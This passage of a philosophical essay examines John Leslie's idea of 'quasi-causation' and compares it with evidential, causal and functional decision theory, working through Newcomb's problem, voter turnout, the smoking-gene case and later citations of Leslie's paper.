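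Robert Grafstein published a similar idea in *An evidential decision theory of turnout* (1991), the same year as Leslie. He argued that members of a political group have much in common, so one member's decision to vote is evidence that the others will too. Under EDT, voting can then have higher expected utility than abstaining, even though a single vote is unlikely to be decisive. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of student notes, most of the article is a formal proof that these assumptions predict turnout close to observed levels.

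In Grafstein's analogy, someone who wants to intercept a colleague with very similar tastes on the way to work should wait on the route that he himself would choose. Dowding thinks this is sound advice but a poor analogy, because a person can use his own tastes to guess where a colleague will walk, but he cannot make the colleague go for a walk by going for one himself.

Leslie never claimed that voting causes others to vote, so the complaint about causation does not refute him. The analogy's other weakness does affect his argument. The person looking for his colleague infers the colleague's route from his own preferences, before he walks anywhere. If he deliberately took the route he disliked, he would have no reason to expect his colleague there. Wikisum likewise argues that someone who really wants to abstain but votes anyway should not infer that similar people will also overcome their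 reluctance.

The correlation may not survive once voters know their own motives. Democrats presumably behave alike because they share motives like a sense of duty, a dislike of the other candidate and a desire to stay in bed. A voter who knows how strong each of these is in her can estimate what similar people will do before she decides anything. Her decision may then add little or nothing to the estimate, in which case the 0.0001 in the example shrinks toward zero.

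Some correlation could remain if people also share a way of weighing their motives, so that one person's close decision is evidence about other people's close decisions. The prisoner's replica is an extreme case, because it goes through the same deliberation as he does, down to any last-minute change of mind. Knowing his motives therefore does not tell him in advance what it will do. Much less correlation may remain among voters. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* defends voting on grounds close to Leslie's, but allows that it may be irrational for people who expect few others to vote for similar reasons. Very few people can be voting because of quasi-causation. Surveys that Dowding summarizes find that people vote to express a preference, to help their candidate and because they feel they ought to.

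Some evidence, however, suggests that people treat their own choices as if these affected what similar people do. Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) reported two experiments on whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. In the first, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They had heard that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with better health and a longer life. The experimenters told half of them that people with the healthy type tolerate cold better after exercise, and the other half the opposite. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, almost all the students changed how long they kept their arm in the water in the direction said to indicate a healthy heart.

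In the second experiment, participants imagined supporting one of two parties, each with four million supporters, in a country with another four million independents. One group read that the independents would decide the election and that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. People in the second group were more willing to vote and more likely to think that their decision would affect whether fellow supporters voted, a belief Quattrone and Tversky called the "voter's illusion". According to Wikisum, answers to a hypothetical questionnaire may not match what people do in a real election.

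Quattrone and Tversky saw the same confusion in both experiments, but Leslie would judge them differently. He denied that an act can quasi-cause the bodily condition it indicates, so he would agree that nobody can ensure a healthy heart by enduring cold water. He would defend the voters, provided they thought they were ensuring other votes and not causing them. The voting experiment suggests that many people find such reasoning natural, but that is not evidence that it is correct. Dowding speculates that evolution may have favored it because populations that reason this way do well, but adds that this would not make it rational in the classical sense.

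### Responsibility for what others do

Leslie also draws the moral conclusion that sharing quasi-causal responsibility does not reduce it. In his example of a party of identical Democrats, each person ensures every Democratic vote and is therefore responsible for all of them. Someone who stays in bed instead of voting is not excused because millions of others are equally responsible. This does not increase the total number of votes, since each person ensures the same tens of millions.

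In the symmetric universe, if the traveler murders someone, his double commits a matching murder in the other half. Each man causes one death but, on Leslie's view, ensures two. Leslie thinks something similar may hold among ordinary people, since a person tempted to murder may resemble millions of others facing the same temptation, perhaps centuries earlier or later. He writes that he has found no "immensely strong reason" for treating responsibility for what one ensures without causing as entirely different, morally, from responsibility for what one causes.

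The main objection is that the second victim died because of a decision the double made for himself. The traveler did not attack that victim, and he did not help or encourage the double. If the traveler is still to blame, a murderer today could share the blame for a killing that a stranger with a similar temperament committed three hundred years ago. The objection allows that two people may each be fully to blame for the same result, as when they push a car off a cliff together, but in that case both take part in the act.

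Leslie's argument is also better suited to decisions than to blame. If the double would hold back whenever the traveler did, the traveler has reason to count both deaths when deciding whether to kill. But he may not be guilty of both, because blame may depend on what he did to each victim as well as on what he could have ensured. And if Lewis's account of such conditionals is right and no law requires the symmetry, the double would have killed his victim even if the traveler had held back.

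## Where quasi-causation stops, and how it compares with other theories

Two people can act alike without either ensuring what the other does, because quasi-causation requires similar behavior to come from similar causes. Suppose one man swallows twenty aspirins because he thinks they will cure him, and another swallows twenty because he hopes they will kill him. Leslie calls this illusory quasi-causation, because no basic similarity in their natures makes the two men act alike.

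Leslie also limits what an act can ensure where such causes exist. Suppose that genes which lead to a serious disease also tend to make people smoke. A person who smokes may then quasi-cause an identical twin to smoke, but Leslie denies that the person would even tend to quasi-cause the twin to develop the disease. He allows quasi-causation of the behavior but "NOT of those similar causal factors themselves".

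Another of Leslie's examples fits the same rule. Several colonels, momentarily out of touch with one another, each refuse to obey a disgusting command. Each refusal ensures the others because the colonels all arrived at the military academy with much the same human decency, but no colonel's refusal ensures that he was decent when he arrived.

### The smoking gene

This restriction gives Leslie an answer to the medical cases that made causal decision theory attractive. Suppose that a gene always causes a disease and also inclines people to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 5 to the person choosing and the disease costs 100. The probability of having the gene is 0.8 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who abstains. A simple application of EDT gives:

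- Smoking: 5 − 0.8 × 100 = −75
- Abstaining: −0.2 × 100 = −20

It therefore favors abstaining, although abstaining protects nobody. CDT uses the same probability *p* of having the gene for both acts, so it values smoking at 5 − 100*p* and abstaining at −100*p*, and favors smoking by 5.

Leslie can agree with CDT here. Abstaining does not cause the gene to be absent or, under his restriction, quasi-cause it to be absent. The disease therefore gives the chooser no reason to abstain, and the pleasure of smoking is reason enough to smoke. Leslie's own example concerns a twin's disease, but the restriction applies equally to the chooser's own gene.

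The twin case shows how fine a distinction Leslie draws. Suppose half of all people have the gene, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. These figures produce the probabilities used above. If the twins have the same genes but otherwise decide independently, the probability that the twin smokes is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 when the chooser smokes, and 0.32 when the chooser abstains. By Leslie's reasoning, a chooser who cares about both of them equally should add 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 for the twin's likely extra pleasure, which puts smoking ahead by 6.8. The twin is also 60 percentage points more likely to have the disease if the chooser smokes, which an evidential theorist would count as a loss of 60. Leslie leaves this out, even though the chooser causes neither the twin's smoking nor the twin's disease, and the same gene connects the chooser's act to both.

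Evidential theorists avoid the bad advice in a different way, with the "tickle" defense, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The gene presumably gets people to smoke by giving them an urge to. Once someone notices the urge, giving in to it is no further evidence of the gene. If the urge makes the gene 80% likely, it remains 80% likely whatever the person does. Smoking is then worth −75 and abstaining −80, so EDT also favors smoking by 5.

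The defense depends on people knowing their own urges and on the gene acting through those known urges. A gene that weakened people's resolve at the last second, without their noticing, would leave some of the correlation in place. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter disputed the defense in a 1983 article, *Where the tickle defence goes wrong*. The defense could also be unwelcome to one-boxers, because if knowing one's motives made the choice uninformative about the prediction, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Professor Laplace's computer model avoids this problem because, like the prisoner's replica, it follows the chooser's deliberation to the end.

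Leslie does not need to assume that people know their urges, because he excludes the gene however much the act reveals about it. But he must explain why it should be excluded.

### A predictor without a replica

Leslie does not discuss a predictor who works without a replica, so we have to apply his rule to a new case to infer what his view implies about one. Suppose the professor has discovered a gene that inclines people to take one box. He tests each chooser, puts the million in the box if the gene is present, and leaves the box empty if it is not. His predictions are right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

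Leslie's argument for one-boxing depends on what the model did, and here there is no model. The chooser could ensure that the million is in the box only by ensuring that he has the gene, which the restriction rules out. One-boxing is still excellent evidence of the million, but Leslie insisted that quasi-causation is more than evidence. He therefore seems to have no reason left for one-boxing, even though one-boxers still average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

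The chooser might find the same twenty thousand notes in the opaque box with either kind of professor, and have no idea which kind he was facing. Let *r* be his confidence that the professor runs a model. If there is a model, one-boxing is better by $979,000. If there is only a gene test, two-boxing is better by $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better overall when

979,000*r* > 1,000(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 1/980.

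So a chooser who thinks there is even a 0.2% chance of a replica should take one box. The restriction changes the advice only when he is almost certain that there is no replica. The problem therefore matters less in practice, but it is still odd that a discovery about the professor's methods should reverse the right choice when his accuracy stays the same.

Leslie could reply that a gene test would never achieve such a record, because his chooser decides at the last moment, often as randomly as he can, and no gene determines twenty thousand choices made that way. The professor would need to read the chooser's brain in detail and then work out what a brain in that state would do. Working that out step by step amounts to running a replica, given that Lewis was willing to count beads on an abacus as one.

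This is a good reply when the prediction is nearly perfect. It is much weaker when the predictor is right 60% of the time, a case in which Leslie said he would still take one box. A gene test or a questionnaire might well be that accurate.

Leslie could instead say that the test is a crude replica of the chooser, since he is generous about what counts as a replica. A man and a frog will both withdraw a limb when a pin pricks it, and he says they are "to that extent each other's replicas". He would even let people say that one bouncing marble quasi-causes a similar marble to bounce, though he thinks saying so would be of little interest. By this standard, a program that prints "one box" whenever it detects the gene could perhaps count as a very crude replica of the chooser.

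But then the smoking case becomes strange. Imagine a clinic that tests for the smoking gene, prints "smoker" or "abstainer", and pays a reward to everyone it labels "abstainer". If the printout counts as a replica's choice, a person can quasi-cause a favorable printout by abstaining, and so has a reason to abstain for the reward. Yet the same person has no reason to abstain to avoid the disease, although the printout and the disease both depend on the gene. It is hard to believe that having a reason to abstain depends on whether the gene affects the outcome through a printout.

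Leslie might exclude the program because it only detects the gene, whereas a replica must resemble the chooser in its nature. But the professor's computer also depends on measurements of the chooser for its resemblance. The difference between a detector and a model then seems to be one of detail. Leslie says only that replicas must behave in ways "sufficiently alike", and that what is sufficient depends on the circumstances.

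### Why the act and not its causes?

The restriction does not follow from the conditional that defines quasi-causation, which is that the double would throw if the traveler did. In a deterministic universe, the double throws only if the earlier state of the universe leads him to. So if the traveler threw, and the laws of nature still held, the earlier state would have been one that led the double to throw. By the same definition, the traveler also ensures that the earlier state was of this kind.

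Reading the conditional in Lewis's usual way, with the past held fixed, does not help, because the traveler then ensures neither the double's throw nor anything about the earlier state of the universe. On the backtracking reading, he ensures both the throw and its causes. Only a law of symmetry might let him ensure the throw without its causes, and no such law applies to the professor's computer.

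A better defense of the restriction appeals to the nature of deliberation. People deciding whether to smoke take their genes and desires as given, and ask what to do in light of them. A replica's act is the outcome of a deliberation like theirs, while the gene is one of the starting points. People might therefore reasonably treat their replicas' acts as part of what they are deciding, without treating their own genes and desires that way.

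This is plausible for the professor's computer and for the double. It fits Leslie's wider claims less well, because he also applies quasi-causation to fish that flee together and wolves that attack together, and his voters may share only a slight tendency to get out of bed. If counting a replica's act is justified by shared deliberation, it is not justified in most of those cases. If similar behavior is enough, it is again unclear why similar genes should not count.

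### Neighboring theories

Leslie accepts the causal theorist's account of what causes what but denies that only causes should matter to a choice. When there is a replica, he usually gives the same advice as an evidential theorist, though he claims that the act is more than evidence of what the replica does. When the act reveals only a shared cause, he agrees with the causal theorist.

Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality, which leads to cooperation by a similar route, in *Scientific American* in 1983. He argued that if all the players in a Prisoners' Dilemma are rational and know this about one another, they will all reach the same answer, so each should choose whatever is best when everyone chooses it. Leslie's argument does not require people to be rational, since products of British public schools and inmates of prisons can replicate one another's behavior, to any degree, without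 being rational at all. Leslie also warned that in some situations, such as a proposed revolution against a tyranny, it would be "very poor and immoral advice" to encourage people to assume that many others will do as they do.

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, question the causal facts that Leslie accepted. If declining the thousand dollars causes the predictor to have put in the million, CDT also recommends one-boxing. One way to defend that causal claim is to tie causation to the agent's viewpoint, so that an act causes whatever it is an effective means of bringing about. Price and Liu argue that CDT then either agrees with EDT or has to give way to it. If causation is instead independent of the agent's viewpoint, they think it is a mystery why it should constrain rational choice.

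Their first option would make both Leslie's prefix "quasi-" and the replica unnecessary, since one-boxing could be an effective means of getting the million from a professor who only reads genes. They would still have to explain why abstaining is not an effective means of avoiding the smoking gene. A natural answer is that the correlation would disappear among people who chose freely and with full knowledge of their motives, which is close to the tickle defense.

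The theory closest to Leslie's view is probably functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper of that name. They treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that turns a description of a situation into a choice. A person and an accurate model of that person compute the same function, so they must get the same output, just as two calculators must give the same answer for 7 × 8. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one should choose as if deciding the function's output everywhere it is computed. They therefore recommend one-boxing when the predictor runs such a model, and smoking when a gene causes both the habit and the disease.

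This gives a clearer reason than Leslie's for counting the copy and ignoring the gene, because the gene is not an output of the function. But it makes it harder to say what a person should do about a rough copy, since two different functions need not have the same output. Leslie's looser notion of a replica covers voters and prisoners easily.

| | Predictor runs a model | Predictor only reads a gene | Gene causes smoking and disease |
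|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, applied simply | One box | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Leslie | One box | Both boxes, unless the test counts as a replica | Smoke |
| Functional decision theory | One box | Both boxes, unless the test computes the chooser's decision procedure | Smoke |

### What other philosophers did with the paper

Leslie's argument has attracted little discussion. PhilArchive lists five works that cite it, none of which replies to it directly. Searches found no direct reply elsewhere, though one may exist. Ahmed's 2018 collection for Cambridge University Press, *Newcomb's Problem*, does not include Leslie's paper in its bibliography.

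Phil Dowe uses "quasi-causation" differently from Leslie. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, he applies it to cases where something fails to happen. For example, nobody throwing a rock at a window quasi-causes the window not to break, provided that a throw would have caused it to break. In *Would-Cause Semantics*, Dowe (2009) describes this relation as a stand-in for causation that essentially involves counterfactuals about genuine causation.

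Dowe and Leslie both use the term "quasi-causation", but this does not show that they share a theory. Dowe thinks that causation and quasi-causation play very similar practical roles, which resembles Leslie's view. A causal theorist can readily accept Dowe's claim about the window, because a person standing there with a rock really could break it, whereas the traveler has no comparable way of acting on the double's arm. The bibliography of Dowe's chapter does not mention Leslie.

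Howard Simmons, a one-boxer, comes closer to Leslie's concerns. His *Why You Should One-Box in Newcomb's Problem* (2015) makes the same point as Leslie's actor example, using a button that puts $100 in the opaque box just before opening it. A second button yields only the $10 in the transparent box, yet the dominance argument seems to favor it. Simmons then says that in Newcomb's problem the choice also affects the probability that the money is there. Causal theorists accept this only in the sense that the choice is evidence about the money, so the argument does not persuade them.

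Simmons says that people can one-box so that the predictor will have filled the box, and that they need not say this causes her to fill it. He notes in a footnote that Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", but does not examine Leslie's argument. He adds that he would sooner accept backwards causation than give up one-boxing.

In an appendix to his paper, Simmons responds to the philosopher Graham Priest, who had argued that whatever amount is now in the opaque box, that amount plus $10 is more. Simmons replies that if the amount is $100, a person who took both boxes would not get it, since two-boxers get only $10. A causal theorist would say that this person would get $110. To defend his reply, Simmons needs a reason to think that the past would have been different if the choice had been different. Leslie tries to supply one with his conditional about replicas.

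*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (Hill 2022) discusses Leslie more fully than any other paper on the list, though its subject is Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as this one. Some philosophers object that this view would make it pointless to save a drowning child. They argue that one child is saved either way, because if you save the child, a counterpart of yours in another world lets a similar child die, and if you do not, the counterpart saves that child.

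Hill answers on Lewis's behalf with the dominance argument. The counterpart's act is causally independent of yours, and whatever the counterpart does, one more child is saved if you save the child. Lewis took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he could consistently give this answer. Hill is undecided between one-boxing and two-boxing, and claims only that the two problems should be treated the same way.

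Hill mentions Leslie while discussing Mark Heller, who held that if an outcome is inevitable given what a person does, it does not matter whether causation makes it so. Hill compares this view with Leslie's story of the double and replies that two-boxers think the source of the inevitability does matter. However, Hill's abridged quotation from Leslie is misleading because it presents "I control what my double does" as an assertion. In the original, those words end a question about why anyone would deny such control, and Leslie immediately answers that "grounds for denying it are easy to find".

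Hill also treats it as irrelevant that a replica does the same as you while the counterpart does the opposite. For Leslie this difference should matter a great deal, because he requires similar behavior that comes from similar natures. A counterpart who lets a child die because every possibility has to occur somewhere does not meet that condition. Leslie could therefore take one box from the professor without losing any reason to save the child.
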